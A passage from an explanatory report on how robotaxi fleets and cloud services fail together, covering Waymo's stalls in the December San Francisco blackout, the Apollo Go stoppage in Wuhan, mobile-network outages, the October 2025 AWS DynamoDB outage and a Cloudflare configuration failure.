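Waymo has published its approximate staffing but treats the rate of requests as confidential. The 7,000 crossings still allow a rough estimate of the agents' workload. If every crossing had produced a request that took an agent a full minute, the total would have been 117 hours of work. Seventy people could do that in an hour and forty minutes, and the crossings were probably spread over a much longer period. Dark signals alone should therefore not have overwhelmed a full pool of agents working at normal speed. Perhaps far fewer than 70 agents were free for San Francisco, answers took much longer than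 usual, or the cars were sending many other requests, for instance about blocked lanes. The published figures are not enough to tell which of these happened.

A simple calculation illustrates how such a backlog grows. It uses 800 cars in the area, which is close to the true number, but the other inputs are pure assumptions. Each moving car needs an agent's help once an hour, 20 agents are available, and each request takes two minutes to answer because the streets are jammed. The agents can then handle 600 requests an hour, but 800 arrive at first, so the backlog starts growing by about three cars a minute. After 55 minutes, the time Waymo took from the start of the surge to the suspension, about 120 cars are stopped, and a car that asks for help at that point waits about 12 minutes.

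The growth slows after that, because a stopped car sends no new questions. It ends when the cars still moving ask only as much as the staff can answer:

cars stopped = cars in the area − (answers per hour ÷ requests per moving car per hour)

With these inputs that is 800 − 600, or 200 cars, and each stop lasts 20 minutes. Small changes to the inputs make a large difference:

| Assumptions | Answers possible per hour | Cars stopped at once | Length of each stop |
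|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents, 2 minutes each, 1 request per car per hour | 600 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| Same, but answers take 3 minutes | 400 | 400 | 60 minutes |
| Same, but 30 agents | 900 | about 26 | about 2 minutes |
| Same, but half as many requests | 600 | about 13 | about 2 minutes |

If each answer takes one minute longer, the number of stopped cars doubles and the wait triples. With ten more agents, almost no cars remain stopped. The inputs in the first row would produce about 1,593 stops, the number Waymo logged, in just under three hours. Other combinations would fit as well, so the match is not evidence for these inputs.

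The formula's estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it treats the cars as independent. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car independently will not find that order. Smith also suspects that poor sorting of requests can make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

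### What it did to the emergency services

The blackout made the city's emergency services busier. The 911 centre took 3,978 calls, against 2,785 on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold, including one call that lasted 53 minutes.

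An ambulance left at 5:14 p.m. for a spot near Natoma and 7th Streets. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask Waymo to move a car blocking its way, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At the Grant Avenue fire, the first unit got through in four minutes, but a Waymo blocked a later one. The city had messaged the robotaxi companies at 5:32 p.m. to avoid the area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold about that car. At the substation, where a fire had caused the blackout, firefighters had to move a Waymo themselves to make room for the units behind them. Nobody has shown that the car prolonged the blackout.

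The city identified 42 separate robotaxi incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA regards these transit figures as a serious undercount because its staff had more urgent work than reporting robotaxi incidents.

The Grant Avenue case is an escalating failure in the strict sense because the stalled car made an unrelated emergency harder to deal with. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed its hotline answers, according to SFCTA, so the problem the dispatchers were calling about also delayed their calls. Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted Waymo's management directly and got through almost at once. The city had a similar but smaller problem on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling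 38 minutes without a useful result and the mayor had to send a text.

Removing a car takes time even with a working line to Waymo. In March 2026, a Waymo got in the way of the emergency response to a shooting in Austin. A police officer needed about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more to switch off the automation and drive it into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). There was no citywide backlog that day, and Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

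### Competing explanations

In the first days, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile link between the cars and the remote staff. Axios reported that the outage did knock out cellular networks. But if the link had failed completely, the agents would have received few requests, and Waymo reports a flood of them. Over 96% of the stops also ended with the car driving on. A slow network could still have lengthened each exchange, and the table shows the effect of an extra minute. Waymo's filing has no connection data to settle this. Smith raised the possibility that the agents answered and the cars rejected the advice, but Waymo's account gives no sign of it.

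Koopman accepts that too many cars needed help at once, but told Fortune that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars ran into trouble. Waymo told the supervisors that it delayed because it wanted to bring passengers to their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

The timeline supports Koopman's view. By about 3 p.m. the company had lost power at its own facilities and dispatchers were calling its hotline, so it had two hours of warning before the surge. Complaints also peaked after the suspension, which makes sense because cars still have to return to base or find parking, and on the way they pass more dark junctions and may send more requests to remote operators. An early suspension is therefore worth much more than a late one. But it would have left some passengers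 struggling to get home, because the city's light rail and the regional railway had also cut their service.

The cars stopped because remote operators had a backlog of unanswered requests, and the late suspension of service left more cars on the street. Neither the backlog nor the delay explains the Waymo at the substation at 2:20 p.m.

### Fewer questions, fewer checks

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote operators. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars there know that a dark signal is part of a wider outage. They then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", product director Chinmay Jain told the supervisors (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert. Waymo mentioned more staff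 for large incidents but gave no numbers.

In the queue model, halving the requests works slightly better than hiring 50% more agents, and it is probably cheaper. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution against cars crossing junctions when they shouldn't. Removing them would reduce frequent, visible delays but add a small risk of collision that is hard to measure. Waymo reports that its cars made the 7,000 crossings without incident. As a rule of thumb, zero accidents in 7,000 trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 1 in 2,300. Some of the cars also had a human's confirmation, so the record is weaker evidence for the safety of crossing without one.

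The exchange is probably still worthwhile in a large blackout, when other drivers are also creeping through the junctions and a stalled car holds up everyone behind it. But it adds a dependency, because someone at Waymo has to notice the outage and mark the right area, and that information has to reach the cars over a mobile network that may also be losing power.

### The Fourth of July, 2026

The next big stranding happened when crowds came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. There was no blackout, so a remedy for dark traffic signals was of no use. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Lurie wrote that the cars had struggled with the growing traffic even before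 the fireworks began. By the end they were stopped in travel lanes, with the city's shuttle buses trapped among them.

Several of the robotaxis that stalled on July 4 then ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them away, according to Popa (2026), *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. A robotaxi can normally go for hours without charging, so it depends only loosely on the grid. In a jam, however, the battery can run down while the car cannot reach its depot. Most of the cars that stopped in December drove on once they had an answer from remote staff or the road cleared, but remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, and the tow truck has to get through the same jam. Neither account covers how busy the remote staff were that night.

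Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first robotaxi in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". The queue formula leaves out this effect, and extra agents would help with it only if they knew which car to free first.

### The 30-second rule and the federal bill

California had already passed a law in 2024, AB 1777, that addresses part of this problem. From 1 July 2026, it requires robotaxi operators to run a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human within 30 seconds. It also provides for emergency geofencing, which lets officials tell the vehicles to keep out of an area. On 20 December, the city could only send its "avoid the area" messages and could not ensure that they were followed. The fire and emergency departments have since asked Waymo to feed those messages directly into its software, but at the March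 hearing the company would not commit to doing so.

Meeting the 30-second limit should not take many people. The dispatchers' 31 calls totaled 156 minutes over about five hours, or about half of one person's time, and most of that was waiting. Two or three staff with no other duties could have answered them, although officers and firefighters in the street might have called as well. The rule requires a company to keep those staff out of the general pool, where a surge of requests from the cars would occupy them. The rule limits how long a caller waits to reach a person, but the ambulance crew also needed the car to move.

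There is little public evidence on how the rule has worked. It took effect three days before the fireworks, and neither KQED nor Popa reports hotline answering times for that night.

At the end of July, Representative Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. According to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026), the bill would require companies to run a round-the-clock hotline and give emergency services a response plan. It would also give officials a process for geofencing and require the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to write national emergency standards. The bill does not fund training for police and fire crews, which Mullin acknowledged as an obstacle. Waymo responded that it supports a federal framework and efforts to standardise how companies work with emergency crews.

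The bill as described does not set a minimum number of remote staff. Within days of the blackout, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety agency, called for regulation of remote assistance itself, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey has asked the agency to investigate the practice, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). San Francisco's request to the state comes closest to addressing the queue of requests for remote help. It asks that every operator write an emergency plan that matches the size of its driverless fleet, test it in exercises with the city and revise it as the fleet grows.

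California's latest restriction on Waymo concerns a different problem. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. The ban does not cover surface streets, where Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, compared with a little over 400,000 on all roads in February.

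## Mobile networks and central servers behind robot fleets

In San Francisco the cars could apparently reach Waymo, but its staff could not keep up with their requests. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China, and the most likely explanation is that they lost contact with their operator's servers. A robotaxi can steer and brake without a connection, so it isn't obvious why losing one would make it stop in the middle of a road.

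### What the link is for

Apart from the driving itself, most of what a robotaxi service does needs a link.

| Function | Where it happens | What changes when the link drops |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing, planning, steering, braking | In the car | Nothing |
| Map | Copy in the car, updates from a server | The copy ages, and new road closures are missing |
| Dispatch | Server | The car gets no new trips but knows its current one |
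| Remote assistance | Staff, through a server | Questions get no answer |
| Health checks | The car measures, staff read the results | Staff cannot see which cars have stopped, or why |
| Software commands | Server | The operator cannot recall the car or keep it out of an area |
| Passenger's call for help | Call centre | The passenger may have to use a phone |

Some kinds of remote support need a much better connection than others. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for slow driverless vehicles on fixed routes, separates monitoring, assistance and a very limited form of remote driving. Reporting a flat tyre takes a few bytes, while an adviser needs pictures and a remote driver needs unbroken video with little delay. Loss of connectivity is the first safety challenge in the Law Commission's *Advice to Government on Remote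 Driving* (2026), written for the British government. DGITM's *Remote intervention* (2024), a French government paper, includes work on the vehicle's connectivity equipment among the remote jobs, but staff can do that work only while some connection survives.

In many warehouses, a central server plans every robot's path, so the robots stop when the server fails. The stoppage costs money but rarely hurts anyone, because the floor is closed to traffic. A drone that loses its link can't simply stop, so its designers have to program it to land or fly home.

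### After the link drops

In a typical design, the car and the server exchange short messages every second or so. The car ignores brief gaps, which happen in tunnels and between masts. If a gap exceeds a set limit, the car treats the link as lost and either finishes the trip, looks for somewhere to park, or stops at once.

All three end in a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the car stops, so it covers a halt in the current lane as well as a drive back to the depot. Chinese regulators use the related term "minimal risk strategy", which also covers how the car reaches that state.

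The limit on how long a car may drive without a signal is a compromise. Suppose each of 500 cars loses its signal for more than ten seconds five times a day, but for more than two minutes only once in 100 days. A ten-second limit would cause 2,500 needless stops a day, and a two-minute limit would cut that to five. But if the server goes down for an hour, neither limit helps, because all the cars reach it and stop at about the same time. Operators would have little warning of this from months of smooth operation in which lost connections were short and scattered.

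Stopping in the lane makes sense when a car's sensors or brakes are no longer reliable, since any further movement could cause a crash. A car that has only lost its connection can still detect its surroundings and steer. Stopping in a fast lane is then riskier than driving on, because other drivers may hit the car and the passenger has no safe way out. The risk also grows with the number of cars that stop, because they block the roads that rescuers and tow trucks need.

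### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, run by the search company Baidu, is China's largest robotaxi service. Its driverless area in Wuhan covers 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police started receiving calls about blocked roads at 8:57 p.m. Two passengers' accounts put the start a little earlier. One, surnamed Zhou, boarded at about 8:30, and her car stopped after more than ten minutes. The other, surnamed Lu, complained at about 10:40 that he had been stuck for nearly two hours. Both cars therefore stopped soon after 8:40, which points to a single event.

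GDN Online attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic police officer in a video. Baidu has not published a number. The company had hundreds of cars in the city, so either many kept going or many stopped where the police did not count them.

Lu's robotaxi stopped on an elevated stretch of Wuhan's Third Ring Road, with lorries passing on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video in which Lu's calls to the number on the rear-seat screen repeatedly disconnected. Lu reached a hotline, waited nearly an hour for a specialist who never came, and then called the police, who arrived at around 11 p.m. Another passenger, Zhou, waited an hour and a half until passing traffic officers helped, and was still charged the full fare. FintecDaily, quoting another outlet, reports that a third passenger pressed the SOS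 button, got an answer within seconds, was told there was a network fault, and walked away.

Police pointed out that the doors opened, but several passengers thought the traffic outside was more dangerous than staying in the car. Police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars, and CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* cites a count of at least three accidents.

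The in-car message promised the third passenger help in about five minutes. A company can do that when one car breaks down, but if ten field workers each need half an hour per car, 100 cars take five hours, and the jams make each visit longer.

### What stopped the cars

Police called it a suspected system failure, and the recorded message in Lu's car cited a "network issue". The city's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. By late July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Baidu still had not done so by early September, so any more specific explanation is inference.

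Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a simultaneous stoppage more likely came from a breakdown in communication between the cars and the servers than from the driving software. This is plausible, but stopping at the same time only shows that the stoppages had a common cause. A faulty command or bad map update sent to all the cars at once would look the same to an observer. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese news portal, states as fact, without a source, that a lost cloud link triggered the minimal risk strategy.

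Lu and Zhou could both phone the company from elevated roads, and residents posted about the stoppage as it happened, so the public mobile networks were working at least in those places. The third passenger's SOS call went through from the car itself. This evidence suggests that the fault was in Baidu's servers, or in some connection that only its cars used, rather than in the radio link. It isn't conclusive, because voice calls and driving data may travel by different routes.

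Lu also told Wang that the car left the main carriageway after the SOS system responded, but City News Service reported that police and an Apollo Go driver escorted Lu off the road. If the car did move by itself, it had been able to drive all along, and its designers had chosen in advance to have it stop in a live lane.

The industry had already known for almost four years that one server could halt a fleet. In May 2022, Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, lost contact with its whole San Francisco fleet for about 20 minutes, according to internal documents that Wired saw. On 28 June that year, nearly 60 of its cars stopped around the city within 90 minutes after losing touch with a company server, and some of them blocked a street until staff came.

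Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, calls the San Francisco blackout "probably the closest parallel" to Wuhan. The streets looked alike, but Waymo had too few remote advisers to answer its cars' requests, and more staff would have shortened the disruption. If Baidu's cars lost contact with their servers, extra advisers could not have reached them.

### Permits, and rules about where to stop

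In April, three Chinese ministries called in officials from the cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their operations. They also suspended new permits for level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), another Bloomberg report. Companies could not add cars, start tests or enter new cities, but Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running. CarExpert attributes an earlier freeze, in late 2024, to a similar Baidu stoppage, but Bloomberg's explanation, protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs, seems more reliable.

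The national review ended in late June, and some cities started to issue permits again. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. In Wuhan, residents saw Apollo Go cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August passengers could book in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). These are outer districts with simpler traffic. FintecDaily reported that users in one of them complained on social media that no car accepted their orders for a long time.

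China also issued its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Sun Hang, who helped draft it, says in 华龙网's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026) that a level 4 car carrying out its minimal risk strategy should try to stop in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. A middle lane of the Third Ring Road would not qualify. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, the June draft went further and required the car to cope by itself, without leaving the problem to remote staff, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. If it keeps the June wording, it bans the behaviour that most people suspect occurred in Wuhan.

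*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide that its compiler built with language models and does not consider authoritative, summarises Shanghai's rules for driverless cars, in force since 30 October. An operator must send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. It must also have one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. Waymo has about one agent for every 43 cars, though its agents answer questions and do not watch each car. An operator can easily meet the 15-minute rule when one car breaks down. If a lost connection stopped 100 cars at once, the operator would need close to 100 people ready to leave, and the remote officers would be little help because they reach the cars over that connection.

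### Why mobile networks go down with the power

A mobile mast needs electricity, a line to the rest of the network (usually fibre), and a working core, which is the central software that identifies each SIM card and routes its data. A power cut can shut down both the mast and the equipment along the line.

Most cell sites have batteries that last a few hours, and some have generators. In 2007, after Hurricane Katrina, the US Federal Communications Commission ordered carriers to keep eight hours of backup power at cell sites. The carriers challenged the rule in court, the White House budget office rejected it in 2008, and it never took effect. California now requires 72 hours, but only in areas with a high fire risk. It adopted that rule after the deliberate power cuts of October 2019, when more than half of the cell sites in Marin County, just north of San Francisco, went out of service.

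Cell sites tend to fail together. If a carrier installs similar batteries across a district, they all start discharging when a blackout begins and run out within a few hours of each other. A fleet that runs without trouble for the first three hours could lose coverage in the fourth, when its staff may already be busy with dark traffic lights.

In a power cut, the mobile masts that still work become congested long before their batteries run out. Home routers switch off, and the phones that were using them move to the mobile network. If 80% of a district's phone traffic normally goes over Wi-Fi and people keep up just a quarter of that on mobile data, the load on the masts doubles from 20% of the district's normal phone traffic to 40%, with fewer masts to carry it. A driverless car that needs remote help must send pictures over the same network.

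Crowds can also stall a robot fleet by overloading the mobile network, even when the power is on. On 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stalled in San Francisco's North Beach, a day after California had allowed the company to expand. Cruise blamed a music festival on the other side of the city for overloading the wireless network. That doesn't explain why a slow network would leave a car stopped in the road.

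A mobile network's core software can disconnect every customer even when all the masts have power. On 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added wrongly configured equipment to the company's network, and the network disconnected every device. The FCC found that the outage lasted at least 12 hours and blocked more than 92 million calls.

### The Verizon outage

Verizon's outage of 14 January 2026 lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers, many of whom could not call or text. Many phones showed "SOS mode", which normally means a phone has no service from its own carrier but can make emergency calls through another. Other carriers' masts were evidently still working, so a second SIM card from a different carrier would have helped.

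Two weeks later the FCC opened an inquiry, with comments due by 16 March. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026) asks whether data services also failed, how businesses and hospitals coped, whether emergency call centres received callers' numbers and locations, and whether police and fire crews lost the priority service they rely on. It does not ask about automated vehicles and contains no evidence on whether the outage stopped any AI fleet. Stoppage records like those Waymo gave California's regulator after the blackout would show whether any fleet stopped.

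A mobile network outage could also cost a fleet much of its service even if every car stays online, because passengers on the failed network cannot order cars with their phones. A police officer whose phone is down cannot call the hotline that robotaxi companies in California must now answer within 30 seconds. If the car, the passenger and the officer all use the same carrier, one software fault there stops the passenger from ordering a ride, the operator from monitoring the car and the officer from reporting that it is in the way.

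### What the remedies still share

The usual advice to put SIM cards from two carriers in each car works well against a failure like Verizon's but badly in a long blackout, because both carriers draw on the same grid. Carriers also share a less visible dependence on navigation satellites. Alves and colleagues point out that mobile networks use satellite signals to keep their clocks in step, so a disturbance to those signals could affect several carriers at once. As the earlier calculation of shared causes showed, a third carrier adds little protection once such common faults dominate.

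A satellite link doesn't depend on local masts or the local power grid, but it needs a clear view of the sky, which a car in a tunnel, a garage or a street of tall buildings may not have. Alves and colleagues also doubt that low-orbit satellites can meet the growing demand for high-capacity services, and a fleet's cameras produce a lot of data. Satellite networks depend on core software too. Starlink, the largest, went down around the world for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025, and its owner, SpaceX, blamed software in its core network.

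Both remedies protect the route between the car and the operator's servers, so neither helps if the servers fail, as probably happened to Cruise in June 2022 and quite possibly to Baidu. Alves and colleagues favour moving some of the computing close to the masts, so that a region can keep working when it is cut off from the central servers. But a small data centre at the foot of a mast may lose power when the mast does.

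More on-board autonomy is the most effective protection against a lost link, because a car that can drive without remote help can finish its trip whichever part of the link has failed. The benefit depends on how often the car needs help. Suppose 100 cars lose their link with 20 minutes of driving left, and each needs human help once an hour on average, at random. About 28 of them will get stuck before they arrive (1 − e^(−1/3) = 0.28). If they need help only once in ten hours, about three will. Fleets that rarely need remote help therefore cope best without it, provided they also rarely need it on bad days, when traffic lights are dark and roads are closed.

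Cars that can drive without a network connection can still fail together, because they usually run the same software and one defect can appear in all of them. The operator needs the connection to send a correction. It also needs the connection to order a car to stop, for example when it has just found a dangerous fault or firefighters have closed a street. A sensible compromise is to let a car that loses contact complete its current trip, take no new passengers, and park off the road within a fixed time. This limits the operator's loss of control to perhaps half an hour and still gets passengers to their destinations.

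## Cloud regions and the services inside them

The servers that dispatch a robotaxi or check a chatbot user's login usually sit in a cloud region. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google run most of the world's rented computing, and AWS alone accounts for about 30% of it, according to PPC Land. A fault in one region can therefore interrupt services at thousands of otherwise unrelated companies.

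### Zones and control planes

A region contains several availability zones, usually three. Each zone consists of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network lines. The zones are far enough apart that one fire or flood should not reach two of them, but close enough to exchange data within a few milliseconds. To keep a program running if a data centre fails, a customer runs copies of it in every zone. A load balancer distributes incoming requests among only the copies that are working.

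This protection needs spare capacity. If the servers in each of three zones are 60% busy and one zone fails, the other two rise to 90% and can handle the load. If two zones fail, the last one would need 180% of its capacity.

It also has a gap, because the zones share software. Every cloud service has a part that does the work, such as a server that answers requests, and a control plane that manages resources, for example by starting new servers, updating addresses and deciding which machines receive traffic. Customers want one place to order a server and one address for a database, whichever zone it is in, so the zones of a region commonly use the same control plane.

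If each of three zones is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, all three are down together for a billionth of the time, or about 0.03 seconds a year. If the control plane also has one 15-hour failure every five years that stops the customer's service in all three zones, that adds an average of three hours of downtime a year, which a fourth zone would not reduce.

When the control plane fails, a program on servers that are already running can carry on until it needs another server, a new address or a fresh login. In practice, most large services need one of these within hours.

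### How a database lost its address

Many customers and many of AWS's own services use DynamoDB, an AWS database. Late on 19 October 2025, it became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events to the minute. AWS commits to publishing such a summary when, for example, a significant share of requests to a control plane fail.

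A program that needs DynamoDB first looks up its address in the domain name system. Behind that one address are many load balancers, and the list changes constantly as machines join, fail or fill up. A program called the Planner writes successive plans, each of which lists the load balancers to use. Other programs, called Enactors, copy the plans into the directory. AWS ran three Enactors in three different zones so that the loss of a zone would not stop the updates. But all three took their plans from the same Planner and wrote to the same records, and two of them collided:

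1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to work through the addresses. It met unusual delays and had to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Enactor B picked up one of the newest and quickly applied it to every address.
3. Enactor B then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
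4. At that moment Enactor A reached the main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
5. Enactor B's clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one, and the address record was left empty.
6. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

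The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, which stopped every new connection. An outdated list of load balancers in the record would probably have kept most traffic moving for a while. The race required at least two Enactors, so the redundancy that protected the address updates against the loss of a building also made this fault possible.

### Twelve hours of recovery

Engineers traced the fault to the address record 50 minutes into the event and restored the record two hours and 37 minutes into it. The event lasted 14 and a half hours, so more than 80% of it came after the repair.

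| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the faulty record |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record, but new servers still fail to start |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the server-management system |
| 5:28 a.m. | New servers start again, many without a network connection |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
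| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of "unhealthy" capacity |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | All server launches work normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | AWS's end time for the event |

The first delay came from EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management system keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes by checking the machine's state. These checks need DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running were unaffected, but a machine without a lease cannot host new ones. Customers who asked for new servers got "insufficient capacity" errors although the machines were healthy.

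When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew all the expired leases at once, and there were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them. To illustrate with invented numbers (AWS does not publish the real ones), if 100,000 machines needed renewals and the system could process 1,000 a minute with a ten-minute limit per attempt, only 10,000 would succeed on the first attempt. The rest would time out in the queue and rejoin it, and if the system still spent time on timed-out attempts, it would soon do little else. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several measures before they restricted new requests and restarted parts of the system, which emptied the queues.

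The second delay came after new servers began starting at 5:28 a.m., because the system that connects them to the network had hours of postponed settings changes to process.

The load balancers' health checks caused the third delay. They tested new servers before the servers had received their network settings, recording failures and then, a little later, successes. Healthy equipment repeatedly dropped out of service and returned. The alternating results overloaded the health-check system and triggered an automatic failover that removed capacity from whole zones. Engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. to fix the problem.

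Automation also removed servers that the region could not yet replace. It shut down some of the servers behind Lambda, the service that runs customers' short programs on demand, after health checks failed, and Lambda stayed short of capacity until late morning. Redshift, a data warehouse, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired but could not get new ones. Some customers' data was unavailable until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the address record became empty and well beyond the 14 and a half hours AWS gives for the event. PPC Land counts 142 affected AWS services and puts the end of the event at 3:01 p.m. on 20 October.

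AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition, which suggests that every region had the same defect. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and to test the lease-recovery procedure that had stalled.

### How services elsewhere came to depend on Virginia

AWS builds its regions to fail separately, but some services need a single authoritative copy of their data. User accounts are one example, because a dismissed employee has to lose access everywhere. AWS keeps the master copy of accounts and permissions in Virginia, its oldest region.

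For about an hour and a half that night, some customers in other regions could not sign in to the console, the web page where they manage their servers. This affected people who used an account's main credential and companies whose own login system passed through AWS's common sign-in address. Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with credentials from AWS's permissions service, because Redshift called Virginia to look up which groups a user belonged to. A company's queries in Frankfurt could fail even if its data and servers there were working. Customers whose user names were stored in Redshift itself were not affected. The lookup was a hidden dependency on Virginia, and AWS called it a defect.

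Customers also could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m. The support system switched to another region as planned, but a component that holds account data returned invalid responses, which caused the system to block legitimate users. Its designers had prepared a bypass only for cases where the component did not respond.

A service can also depend on a cloud region indirectly, through other companies. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports that users started losing access to ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity and Amazon's own assistant Alexa+ soon after midnight. ChatGPT's failure was surprising because OpenAI then ran its models mainly on clouds other than Amazon's, chiefly Microsoft's. The most likely explanation is that some supporting service, such as the login or a supplier's database, was in Virginia. The timing fits, since at that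 hour the only fault was that programs could not reach DynamoDB.

The failure also affected human call centres, a common fallback for chatbots. Amazon Connect, the AWS service that many call centres run on, had higher error rates than usual until 1:20 p.m. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff could not sign in. A company that had its support chatbot and its call centre in Virginia could lose both in the same failure.

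### The strikes of 1 March 2026

The October outage began in software and damaged no buildings. On 1 March 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, drones damaged three AWS sites, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and in some places the water used to fight fires caused further damage (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*).

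The UAE region has three zones, and AWS lost two of them. The third zone still had its buildings and power, but some services there were impaired because they depended on the other two. For example, many databases keep a copy of each record in every zone and accept a change only when two of the three copies confirm it. This rule prevents two halves of a split network from recording different balances for the same bank account. If two zones fail, the surviving copy can't get a second confirmation, so the data is safe but nobody can change it. The servers in the third zone would also have had to carry three times their normal load.

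Recovery was slow because it meant repairing buildings in a war zone. Drone activity disrupted the sites again weeks later, Haranas reports, and customers had to move their work to other AWS data centres.

The two lost zones had what Rinaldi and colleagues call a geographic dependency. Zones are spaced apart mostly to guard against accidents, which affect a limited area. An attacker with several drones can target one building in each zone, so twenty kilometres between them offers little protection. On the same day, drones also damaged the AWS region in Bahrain, the obvious backup for customers in the UAE. A region in Europe would have been out of the drones' reach, but banks and public bodies often have to keep their data inside the country. Haranas names no AI service that went down in the strikes, but any chatbot running only in the UAE region would have been as exposed as any other program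 there.

### A file that went everywhere at once

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that blocks attacks and speeds up delivery. A large part of the web, including many AI services, receives its traffic through this network. On 18 November 2025, the network began returning error pages at about 11:20 UTC. Cloudflare (2025) explained the causes the same day.

One of Cloudflare's products estimates whether a visitor is a person or a bot, using a machine-learning model. The model reads a file that lists the traits it should consider, and Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, so that the model keeps up with new kinds of bot. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The query behind it then returned many rows more than once. The traffic software had a limit of 200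 traits, against about 60 in normal use, and when the file exceeded the limit, the software crashed. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but twice 60 is well below 200, so there must have been more duplicates than that.)

The failure came and went at first because only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad. The engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence. The engineers restored an older file at 14:30, and everything worked again at 17:06.

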